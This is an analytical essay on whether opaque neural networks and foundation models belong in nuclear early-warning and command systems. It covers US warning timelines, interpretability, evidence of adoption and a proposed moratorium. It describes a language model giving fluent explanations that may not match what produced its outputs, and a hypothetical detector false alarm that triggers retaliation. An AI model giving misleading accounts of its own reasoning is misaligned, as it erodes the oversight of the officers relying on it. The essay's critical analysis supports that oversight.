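# Should Opaque AI Models Be Kept Out of Nuclear Early Warning and Command Systems?

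## How does nuclear early warning work, and what makes an AI model a black box?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state learns that it is under nuclear attack, decides what to do and passes orders to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has some version of NC3. Several are modernising Cold War equipment, and artificial intelligence (AI) is entering the new systems. Some analysts want a moratorium on one type of AI, neural networks (including large "foundation models"), in the most critical parts of NC3. The moratorium would last until the models work reliably under unusual conditions and people can explain their outputs. Critics answer that such models could reduce false alarms, or that nobody could define, agree on or verify a ban.

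Most of the public detail concerns the United States. Its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system has to meet two competing demands: the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, and no weapon may ever go off without one. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call this the "always/never" requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Early warning is the part of NC3 used to detect launches, assess whether they are an attack and describe the attack to those who must respond.

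### Following one launch through the US system

Suppose a missile leaves a silo in Russia. Its engine burns for several minutes, and infrared satellites in high orbit detect the heat. When the engine cuts out, the hot plume disappears, and large ground radars track the missile as it coasts through space. The radars are in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom, facing the routes a missile would probably take.

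Early-warning satellites record heat, and people and software have to determine from that record whether an attack is under way. In a 2011 instruction, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces, divided this work into detection, discrimination and notification. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted copy that the Nautilus Institute obtained under freedom-of-information law. Detection means distinguishing a launch from aurora, sun glare and interference. Discrimination means working out, from features such as location and direction, whether the launch threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means sending the result to the command centres. STRATCOM concedes in the instruction that it can adjust the balance between catching launches and issuing false reports, but can never eliminate false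 reports. Commanders accept more of them in exchange for speed when short-range missiles are aimed at forces abroad, but want near certainty for an attack on North America.

Satellite and radar data feed into the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024), which is centred on the Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches the continent's skies, then assesses whether North America is under attack. If officers take the event seriously, a series of conference calls begins. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a first round of calls to weigh the warning data, a missile attack conference as evidence of an attack strengthens, and a final conference to oversee the sending of orders. The president joins, hears the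 options and decides alone.

The timetable below for this sequence comes from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer who later became a prominent critic of US launch procedures. His timetable is an informed outsider's reconstruction, not an official document, and it assumes a land-based missile with a flight of about half an hour.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
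|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's plume |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and call in advisers |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm an attack |
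| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order, about half the length of a tweet |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, set targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |

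The last stages seem plausible when compared with older official work. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a 1975 RAND report in which silo-based Minuteman missiles reached high altitude "about seven minutes" after a president's decision.

### Launch on warning and the president's few minutes

This timetable is rushed because of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. An attacker knows where the fixed silos are, so a president who waits may lose the missiles inside them. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) adds that the president could be a target, so even a small strike might threaten the command system itself. Yet the attacker's intentions may become clear only gradually, if at all.

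Launch on warning entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and it remains an option rather than a commitment. Hays writes that officials deliberately leave it uncertain whether a president would fire on warning, after the first explosions or only after the whole attack. The country could still retaliate if the president waited, because submarines at sea are hard to find. In Blair's sequence, they start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already landed. Firing on warning is dangerous because nobody can call back a land-based missile if the alarm turns out to be false.

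The president would have only minutes to think. Blair allows up to seven, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows "at best 2-3 minutes" once officers have established that an attack is under way. (Lewis uses "launch under attack" for firing before the warheads land; Hays uses it for firing after the first ones have landed.) The estimates may differ partly because Blair and Lewis start the clock at different points. On either estimate, a warning tool that saved or wasted two minutes would make a real difference.

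Missiles fired from submarines near the coast leave even less time. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks and "only minutes" for submarine-launched ones, without a breakdown by step. Going by Blair's figures, the steps other than the president's seven minutes take about fifteen: ten to detect, assess and brief, then five to send the order and fire the first missile. If a warhead lands within fifteen minutes of its launch, a president who wants to fire the silo-based missiles before it lands has no time to think, unless officers shorten or skip some of the steps.

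### Two kinds of sensor

The main technical protection against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect heat from a missile's rocket plume, while radar detects radio waves reflected off the missile itself. Sunlight on high cloud may resemble a plume in the satellite's data, but it would not produce a missile track on radar. A second infrared satellite helps locate the missile by viewing the plume from another angle, but it is a weaker check than radar because some misleading heat sources could cause false detections on both satellites.

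Accounts differ on how strictly the principle applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. In Blair's timetable, however, the president has already heard a first briefing by minute 10, when the radars are only beginning to detect anything, and Hays suggests that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. Most likely, one sensor can start the conference, but officers wait for the second before calling the attack confirmed. On Blair's slower figures, confirmation comes at minute 15, two minutes before the president has to choose.

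Satellites and radars also stop serving as independent checks once their data are combined. Two well-known false alarms, in 1979 and 1980, came from a training tape and a failed computer chip, not from a satellite or radar. An AI model that merged satellite and radar data would sit at the same point in the chain, and an error there could corrupt both streams at once.

### Warning, decision support and other countries' systems

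Early warning identifies what is coming, from where and towards what. Decision support helps leaders decide how to respond. Saltini and colleagues describe software that calculates each missile's trajectory, impact point and time to target, checks the tracks against intelligence databases and lets commanders try out "what-if" scenarios. Other tools track the readiness of US forces or compose the launch message once a person has decided, but none of this software makes the decision itself.

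The line between early warning and decision support is less clear than their definitions suggest. Saltini and colleagues list the automated threat assessment in the Cheyenne Mountain system under decision support, although that system is the core of US early warning. A rule that covers only one category will therefore have to name the software it applies to.

Russia's system broadly resembles the American one. Saltini and colleagues describe both as vast systems inherited from the Cold War, with hundreds of ground, air and space nodes serving a single decision-maker. China's system is much simpler and has little old hardware to work around, so China can field new technology quickly. This may also make modern AI easier to add to China's system than to the other two.

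### Three kinds of software, one heat signal

When the satellite registers a hot spot in the first minute, the oldest way to interpret it is with a rule-based system, software that follows instructions written by people. Engineers might write a rule that raises an alert if the source is brighter than a set level, stays that bright for twenty seconds and moves along a path that fits a climbing rocket. Existing warning systems work broadly like this. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based software that identifies a missile's launch and trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation. After an alarm, an engineer can list the conditions that the signal met, run the same data again and get the same answer. The rules may still be bad, and sunlight on cloud could meet all three conditions and cause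 a false alarm, but the engineer can find the condition that let the error through and rewrite it.

With a neural network, nobody writes the conditions. Engineers collect thousands of infrared recordings, label each one "launch" or "no launch", and run a program that adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. What the program adjusts is a set of numbers, the weights. One unit of the network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple function:

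output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are inputs, such as the brightness of single pixels. Training sets the weights (the w's) and the constant b. The function f is fixed, and might, for instance, turn any negative total into zero. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next, and the last unit gives a score between 0 and 1. If the hot spot scores 0.97, for example, the network reports a launch. This is a narrow model, which only classifies infrared recordings.

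If the network had a single unit and three inputs (brightness, duration and speed), its weights would come close to explaining an output of 0.97. A large weight on speed, for example, would mean that speed counted for a lot. But a useful network may have millions of weights, and its inputs are raw pixels. A weight of −0.38 between unit 212 in one layer and unit 57 in the next does not stand for any fact about rockets. Training set it to whatever value reduced the errors on the labelled recordings, without requiring the units to match concepts that people use. Researchers can sometimes work out afterwards what a unit responds to, but the complete record of the calculation is a list of millions of multiplications, which no officer could check against what he or she knows about missiles.

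A model is a black box when people cannot follow its route from input to output well enough to check its reasons, even if its operators have every weight on file. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, warns that a neural network's decision is difficult to understand and "cannot necessarily be replicated". The difficulty of understanding is the deeper problem, because once training has stopped and its weights are fixed, a classifier will normally give the same recording the same score every time. Mishra and Reiner note that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. A fixed network can be predictable, at least on recordings that testers have already tried, without having reasoning that anyone can read.

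A foundation model would probably come in later, when officers and advisers are trying to make sense of the alert. Foundation models are large neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The model might take in the satellite alert, notices of planned rocket tests, intercepted messages and a week of diplomatic reporting, and produce a summary such as "one launch, consistent with an announced test, attack unlikely." It may have many billions of weights, which are no easier to interpret than the classifier's. Its word choice is also usually partly random, so Messmer's point about replication applies more strongly here.

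Foundation models add a new difficulty because they can produce what looks like a reason. If an adviser asks why a model's summary calls an attack unlikely, the model will give a fluent answer, but that answer is another output of the same weights and may not describe what led to the summary. A bare score of 0.97 more obviously needs checking. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, judged language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. Models have become far more capable since that September 2025 assessment, but this bears more on whether they are brittle than on whether they are opaque.

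### Interpretability, explainability and robustness

Writers on AI often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but the difference matters here. Interpretability is how far people can understand a model's inner workings. A researcher who found the units in the classifier that respond to a rocket plume, and showed that the score depended on them, would make the classifier more interpretable. Explainability is how far someone can give reasons for a particular output. A map of the pixels that most influenced the 0.97 score is an explanation in this sense, and so is the language model's paragraph. Such an explanation can be easy to follow and still be wrong about the model.

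A model is robust if it still performs well when its inputs are unusual, degraded or deliberately manipulated. A robust classifier would still tell launches from sunlight when a sensor was failing, when the clouds were of a kind missing from its training recordings, or when an adversary had set out decoys.

A model can be explainable without being robust, and vice versa. The rule-based detector that mistook sunlight for a missile was not robust, though people could read all of its rules. A network might classify every degraded recording correctly without anyone being able to explain how. A moratorium that lasts until models are both robust and explainable therefore sets two conditions, and a model can easily appear to meet the second without doing so. The pixel map may highlight the plume even though the score also depends on something irrelevant, such as a quirk of the satellite that recorded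 most of the launches in the training data.

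## How much AI do nuclear-armed states already use in warning and command systems?

The answer depends on whether AI includes rule-based software, which has helped run US warning systems for decades. There is much less evidence of neural networks in nuclear warning and command systems. That evidence consists of one contractor's software in development, some statements by commanders, and inferences from what the same armed forces do elsewhere.

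Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that AI and machine learning now clearly contribute to many NC3 systems. (Machine learning is software that learns from examples, including neural networks.) But they only assume that the main uses are maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring of forces, and not targeting or advice in a crisis, because secrecy makes it hard to be firmer.

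### Cold War automation and Perimeter

The United States began to automate air defence in the early 1950s with the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE). Its computers combined reports from many radars into one picture of the sky, and officers decided which aircraft to treat as hostile. Hays's history includes SAGE among the systems from which today's NC3 grew. Computers and people still divide the work in this way, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current US early-warning systems as semi-automated.

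The Soviet Union extended automation to retaliation. Its leaders feared that a surprise strike on Moscow would kill everyone with the authority to order a response. Perimeter, a system Western writers often call the Dead Hand, was meant to solve this problem and went on duty in 1985. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, is one of the fullest public accounts and draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system.

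In that account, the leadership would first have to activate Perimeter during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation, while other equipment checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority would pass to a small group of duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

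Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, kept human officers in the launch process. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. It is unclear how strong a check the officers provided, because they would have been cut off from their superiors while sensors indicated nuclear explosions above them. An officer could have refused to launch, but would have had little information on which to base a refusal.

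Perimeter also shows why automation should be distinguished from AI, because it follows rules that people wrote. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still in operation. Little reliable public information exists on whether Russia has since added machine learning or changed the officers' role.

### The US record

Thirty specialists from government, universities and think tanks met in Washington on 27 February 2025 for an unclassified workshop. They broadly agreed that AI was already present in parts of NC3, mainly in early warning and signals processing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). This was what the organisers call "classic" AI, meaning rule-based software. Its uses include fusing data from several command centres for tactical warning.

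The participants were much less certain about newer methods. They thought the United States was "likely" exploring machine learning, and they could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, which produces text or images. They reported only the rule-based software as being in use, and the organisers do not name those systems.

The participants placed early warning among the "low-stakes" uses of AI, reasoning that the software only combines streams of data. This label is surprising because the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose at this stage, which comes after the sensors collect data.

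Old equipment has slowed the adoption of AI. The Federation of American Scientists reports that much of the US system is not modern enough to run AI in operations, and Hays writes that many components use analogue technology that the military is only now replacing with digital. SIPRI (2024) also expected technical and logistical obstacles to limit or slow adoption. But modernisation will remove some of these obstacles, and the workshop's participants knew of no US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI.

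The clearest public example of machine learning for missile warning comes from the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. Agahi writes that in 2024 the company was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify whether it is likely to be a missile, which would let operators discard some false tracks and concentrate on the rest. It has no part in choosing a response. Agahi does not say whether it has entered service. It is also unclear from the term "machine learning" whether the software is a black box, because the term also covers methods simpler than neural networks, some of which people can interpret.

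Commanders' statements are consistent with this but do not name programmes. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that the command would use AI and machine learning to speed up human decision-making. In the passage that Hays reproduces, Cotton also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that adoption had not gone far. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that a year later Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission. Correll was describing the analysis of large data streams. STRATCOM's staff do a lot of analysis outside the warning and launch chain, so his statement does not show that a neural network is running in that chain.

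These statements are hard to reconcile with Shanahan's September 2025 claim that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. They conflict partly because the workshop counted rule-based software as AI, while Shanahan seems to have newer models in mind. But Cotton's testimony is evidence of intent even under the narrower definition. Shanahan quotes that testimony in the same article but omits the sentence about the nuclear systems architecture.

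Some former officials, such as Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and AI policy in the US government, want to go much further. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, McGuire says that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex", with the decision to use nuclear weapons reserved for the president. He expects large benefits for early warning and detection. McGuire is talking about what the United States should build, but his view shows that some people who have made policy have little objection to AI in warning systems.

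### The Pentagon's September 2026 request

The most detailed recent document is a September 2026 request to industry from the Defense Innovation Unit, the part of the Pentagon that buys commercial technology. It invites companies to propose software for combining information about threats from space and missiles. The *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture.

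The software must display new data within five seconds of receiving it, and ideally within two. It should handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal use and bursts of about 5 gigabytes a minute. Bidders may use machine learning, computer vision or more readable methods such as knowledge graphs, which store facts and the links between them. Any system that interprets live video and satellite images at that speed will almost certainly contain neural networks.

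The unit also asks for "transparent reasoning", confidence scores, and a record of where the data came from. Companies must supply documentation that lets the government evaluate their models, training data and test data. These demands are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the unit's hope that the software will find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", because an operator who could not have found a pattern may also struggle to check it in a few seconds. The unit also does not define transparent reasoning, so a language model's own explanation of its output might meet the requirement as written.

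The engine would produce displays for operators and send data directly to other machines to "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". Its alerts should suit three arrangements: an analyst in the loop, a human "on the loop" (who supervises and can step in, but whose approval the system does not wait for), or full automation. The unit does not specify which tasks would get which arrangement. It also gives credit for continuous monitoring and retraining in operation, so the model in use next year could differ somewhat from the one testers approved.

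The unit does not mention nuclear warning, and Military Times reported the request as a missile-defence project, for operators who must quickly decide which incoming weapons to target with scarce interceptors. The two-second goal fits missile defence better than nuclear warning. In Blair's timetable for a nuclear alert, about three minutes pass between the first detection and the warning teams' first report, so saving a few seconds on a display would matter little. Agahi, however, discusses the request as an example of what AI could do for nuclear early warning. The connection is plausible because both jobs involve satellite and radar data on missiles, but it remains an inference.

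Under the contract terms, the Pentagon can follow a successful prototype with a production contract without another competition, and several organisations within the department may use it. A tool that the Pentagon first buys for missile defence could therefore reach other users quickly.

### Rapid integration or a back seat?

Observers disagree about how quickly nuclear-armed states are adopting AI in their nuclear systems. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) describes these states as "rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear weapons operations". The association's director, Kimball (2026), writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to both conventional forces and nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp (2026) describe slower adoption in *Nuclear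 Stability in the Age of AI*. Asked in June 2026 about the Pentagon's priorities, they answered that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat". They said the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although it continued to work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3.

Scharre and Depp's account fits the public record better for the core of the US system. The Arms Control Association's statement comes from a newsletter that names no programme, and the strongest evidence in Kimball's July speech is the two STRATCOM statements, which are vague about where the AI is used. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also calls integration "rapid", but applies the word to "nuclear and nuclear-related weapon systems", a much wider category than NC3.

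Still, the two views conflict less than they appear to. Scharre and Depp were describing only the US defence department's priorities, and they wrote three months before the Defense Innovation Unit's request. The Pentagon can put AI into nearly everything around its nuclear warning software while leaving that software until last. People working within the nuclear system would then see slow adoption, even though it looked fast to outsiders.

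### Russia, China, Britain and France

Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's discussion that how each country is integrating AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret". This is especially true of Russia. Perimeter shows Russia's long interest in automating nuclear command, and its official position is that human judgement remains decisive, but neither fact reveals much about its use of machine learning. Kimball includes Russia in the race to integrate AI but names no Russian programme to support the claim.

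There is more public evidence of AI use in China. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, compares official documents with technical, media and industry reports, and lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese equipment that uses AI for decision-making and situational awareness. An official white paper from November 2025 mentions efforts to build up early warning and nuclear command and control, but most of the available detail on how China's NC3 works comes from secondary sources. Saalman is more cautious about the command structure than about the radars, writing that AI "would ostensibly" help the missile force sift data and pass on warnings.

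*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) finds Chinese interest in using AI for early warning, command and control, and decision-making in both nuclear and conventional forces. The Chinese military is also stepping up work on AI decision support. Interest and research spending do not show that any such system is in service, and Yuan reports that Chinese analysts worry about biased or insufficient data, cyberattack and shrinking decision times. They also argue that if neither side can tell how the other's AI reaches its conclusions, each will find it harder to predict what the other will do in a crisis, a form of the black-box problem that Western writers often overlook.

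A mistaken warning would probably have less immediate effect in China than in the United States, because Kristensen and Korda believe China still stores the great majority of its warheads apart from its missiles. That may be changing. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields, and China is still developing its early-warning system. If China comes to rely on quick warning to protect those silos, it will have a stronger reason to want fast software.

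Britain and France joined the United States in a 2022 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the pledge does not list what software they use. They probably have less need for rapid AI warning, because both rely mainly on submarines that could retaliate after an attack, so neither has to launch within minutes to save missiles in silos. Britain addresses the problem behind Perimeter with written orders. Hays notes that the prime minister gives submarine captains "letters of last resort", with instructions to follow if all communications are lost. British leaders could still encounter American AI indirectly, since one of the large US-linked warning radars is in England and the two countries share warning data.

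### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India has published the outline of its nuclear command. A political council under the prime minister authorises the use of nuclear weapons, and an executive council advises it and carries out its orders. India has said almost nothing about nuclear uses of AI. Saalman points out that a long official list of Indian military AI projects from 2022 does not contain the word "nuclear". There are signs that India uses AI to manufacture nuclear-capable missiles such as the Agni, but that is very different from using it in a warning system.

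Even less is public about the other three. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it publishes no account of how it would control them. Pakistan has outlined its command authority but said little about the software. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system, which could equally mean a machine like Perimeter or standing orders to officers. For all four states, the lack of public information is weak evidence that they use no AI, because adding a commercial model to an intelligence office costs little and would not show up in satellite images.

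### AI that influences a decision from outside NC3

Even a complete inventory of the AI inside NC3 would miss some of AI's influence on nuclear decisions. Shanahan argues that AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional military systems can affect a nuclear decision without being installed in NC3, and considers this indirect integration "all but certain". The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more numerous other sensors, networks and databases feed into them or could.

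An AI mistake could affect how officers interpret a nuclear warning even if the warning system itself contains only readable, rule-based software. Suppose that, during a week of rising tension, an image-recognition model of the kind the Pentagon uses in Project Maven wrongly marks vehicles at a missile base as mobile launchers. An analyst uses a language model to summarise that finding with a dozen other reports, and the summary says that the adversary is dispersing its nuclear forces. Senior officers read it in their morning briefing. Two days later a satellite registers an ambiguous heat signal, and the officers who must assess it already expect an attack. They may not know that AI was involved, which is Shanahan's main worry.

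Companies already sell tools for the early part of this chain. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus Power, a firm with a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. The firm reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. This percentage means little unless we know how hard the predictions were, since it is easy to predict, for example, that a quiet missile base will stay quiet tomorrow.

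Tools outside NC3 can also have a calming influence. Rhombus officials say that during a flare-up between India and Pakistan their software identified activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. If so, the software helped to prevent a misreading, but the claim comes from the company that sells it.

NC3 is also becoming less separate from conventional command systems. In 2024 Cotton said AI could enable "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", and Kimball writes that the Pentagon plans to integrate the two. Once they share networks, software bought for conventional operations can become part of the nuclear system without a separate decision to put it there. The Defense Innovation Unit's engine could enter this way, regardless of what its buyers intend now.

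Shanahan proposes that US leaders require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This would cover the language model's summary in the example above, provided the analyst reported using it, but not the image-recognition model, which is not generative and was used two steps earlier. To trace that model's error, officials would need a record of every model that had processed the evidence, including those in agencies that never thought of their work as related to nuclear weapons.

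## What would a moratorium prohibit, and who has called for one?

Alice Saltini, the lead author of the NC3 overview cited earlier, made the most explicit call for a moratorium in two texts she wrote in 2023. She was then research coordinator at the European Leadership Network (ELN), a pan-European think tank. The texts differ on which models the moratorium would keep out, which systems and countries it would cover, and when it would end.

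In a short commentary, Saltini argues that states should keep neural networks out of "critical NC3 systems", and wants all nine nuclear-armed states to take part if possible. The commentary imagines a war over Taiwan in 2029, in which the United States detects missile launches with a deep-learning model, a neural network with many layers. Its developers trained it on synthetic data, and it has never made an error on a test launch. When it falsely signals a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles, the operator has no time to check, and the United States fires back. Some people blame a submarine drill combined with odd atmospheric conditions, but nobody can trace the error through the model.

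The second text, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), is a longer report that followed two workshops with experts from the five nuclear-weapon states. In it, Saltini asks those five states to keep large language models and other foundation models out of the parts of NC3 where the risks of integration are highest. The request no longer covers India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Saltini had already conceded in the commentary that all nine states would be hard to bring together, whereas the five meet regularly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

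| | Commentary | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Neural networks | Large language models and other foundation models |
| Systems | "Critical" NC3 systems | NC3 areas with the highest integration risks |
| States | Ideally all nine, with talks starting among the five | The five nuclear-weapon states |
| Strictest condition for ending | Models are fully explainable and their limitations solved | Models are entirely interpretable and their risks solved |
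| Loosest condition for ending | States set deployment criteria, or models improve substantially | States agree on a risk framework |

The narrower version might not prevent the disaster in Saltini's scenario, because a launch detector is probably a specialised network for analysing sensor data, and a ban on foundation models would not cover it. Saltini's wording also varies within each text. She limits the halt to critical or high-risk functions in one sentence and refers to NC3 as a whole in another. The November report's summary also replaces "foundation models" with "high-risk AI models", which could include a specialised detector. These versions would ban different things, so negotiators would have to choose between them.

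### When would the moratorium end?

Saltini's strictest condition is that models become "entirely interpretable" and that developers solve the models' technical risks. If "entirely" means that people can account for every step from input to output, the moratorium could become permanent in practice. A later section examines whether full interpretability is attainable. The commentary uses "fully explainable" instead, but Saltini probably means the same thing by both terms, since she defines interpretability in a note as the ability to understand and explain how a model reaches its output.

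The commentary ends with a much weaker condition, under which the halt would last until either states establish robust criteria for deploying neural networks or models become substantially more interpretable and reliable. A government that wanted to deploy a model could cite a few years of good research as substantial improvement, and nothing in the text would show that it was wrong.

According to the ELN's page for the November report, Saltini's halt would last until states have developed and agreed on a comprehensive risk framework. Meeting this condition depends more on diplomacy than on technology. States could sign a framework next year and then deploy models as opaque as today's. The halt could also continue after researchers had made the models perfectly interpretable, if one government refused to sign.

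These differences partly reflect two purposes. A moratorium meant to keep opaque models away from nuclear decisions should end only when a technical condition is met, while one meant to give governments time to write rules could reasonably end once they agree on a framework. Saltini wants both, and describes the moratorium as a pause for reviewing the technology and a way to start international talks. She doesn't say who would decide whether any of the conditions had been met.

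### Saltini's risk profile

To identify high-risk models, Saltini proposes a profile that combines the properties of a model with the place where a state would use it. The profile has five technical measures:

- Transparency is how far people can understand how the model reaches a conclusion.
- Generalisability is how well it adapts to different tasks and subjects.
- Performance is how well it does those tasks, as measured by benchmarks.
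- Scalability is how much it improves with more data and computing power.
- Reliability covers three dangers: confident false outputs ("hallucinations"), weakness against cyberattack, and poor alignment, meaning that the model doesn't follow human values or that people cannot control it.

Saltini argues that models introduce new risks as they grow and improve, especially if they are opaque and can do many things. A mediocre but interpretable model with a single function may therefore be safer than an excellent general one.

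The other half of the profile concerns integration. Saltini sorts NC3 functions by how much damage a failure could do:

| Impact | Saltini's examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the health of equipment, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, strengthening cyber defences, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying preparations for a launch, identifying targets |
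| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

She then distinguishes three levels of autonomy. Light automation handles a single task. A semi-autonomous system does more but leaves crucial decisions to people, and a fully autonomous system decides and acts without them.

Saltini calls this an initial framework that others could develop into a scoring system. It has no weights or cut-off score, and she does not specify which impact levels count as the "highest integration risks". If only the "very high" level counts, the moratorium would ban little more than autonomous retaliation, and she finds that all five states already appear to reject fully automated nuclear decisions. To change much, the moratorium would also have to cover the "high" level.

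### Four systems under the two proposals

The ratings below apply Saltini's definitions to four plausible systems to show where the profile works and where it doesn't. Saltini doesn't score individual products herself. The ratings assume that the moratorium covers both "high" and "very high" impact.

| System | Impact | Autonomy | Does the commentary's ban apply? | Does the November ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
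| Classifier for satellite images of missile bases | High | Light | Yes, if it counts as critical NC3 | Only if it is a foundation model |
| Filter for false missile tracks | Moderate | Light or full | Yes, if it is a neural network | Probably not |
| Language model that briefs leaders | High, if it suggests options | Semi-autonomous | Yes | Yes |
| Communications router | Low | Full | Unclear | No |

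A classifier that examines satellite images for signs that a missile base is preparing to fire has low generalisability and autonomy, because it does one job and an analyst reviews its output. Its impact is high because identifying preparations for a launch is one of Saltini's examples. She also warns that specialised vision models are very risky in satellite-image analysis if they are opaque and prone to hallucination. But the ban she recommends singles out foundation models, so it might not cover an opaque classifier trained from scratch. It would probably cover a similar classifier that engineers had adapted from a large general vision model, even if the two made identical mistakes, since Saltini defines foundation models partly by how easily developers can adapt them to specialised tasks.

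The filter for false missile tracks resembles the Northrop Grumman software described earlier. Analysing sensor data has only moderate impact in Saltini's scheme. The filter's autonomy level is harder to assign. It is "light" because it automates one task, but if it deletes tracks before an operator sees them, it is also "full" because it decides without human intervention. Its most dangerous error would be to delete the track of a real missile. Neither ban would apply if the engineers had used a simple method whose steps people can read.

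Both versions of the moratorium would clearly keep out a language model that suggests responses to leaders during a crisis. Such a model is opaque, works across many subjects and sometimes produces false statements that sound confident. Its impact is high even though the leader still decides. A model that only summarised the situation would be harder to classify, because none of the four impact levels includes summarising. But a summary that describes an attack as "unlikely" can influence a president as much as a list of options.

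The router chooses which cable, radio link or satellite will carry a message. It needs full autonomy because nobody can approve every change of path, but Saltini rates the impact of path selection as low. This is reasonable if other paths remain open when the router fails. It is less convincing if the same fault delays every message, because an emergency conference that starts three minutes late uses up much of the president's time to think. Saltini also writes that reliable communication is essential to every part of NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a discussion among more than 60 specialists, puts message routing and the routing of "tasking orders" in a single category. A tasking order is an instruction to act, so an error in routing one could do more harm than a late status report.

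### The gap over early warning

The biggest problem with the profile is its moderate rating for analysing sensor data. Early warning is mostly sensor data analysis, including the step where software or people decide whether a hot spot is a rocket or sunlight on a cloud. If the moratorium covers only uses rated "high" impact or above, a state could use a neural network for that step and still comply.

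The rating also fits badly with the rest of Saltini's argument. She warns in the same report that one wrong output could lead a system to mistake a natural phenomenon for a missile. Her scheme also gives a higher rating to a model that looks for launch preparations than to one that reports a launch, even though the president's time to decide starts running when a launch is reported.

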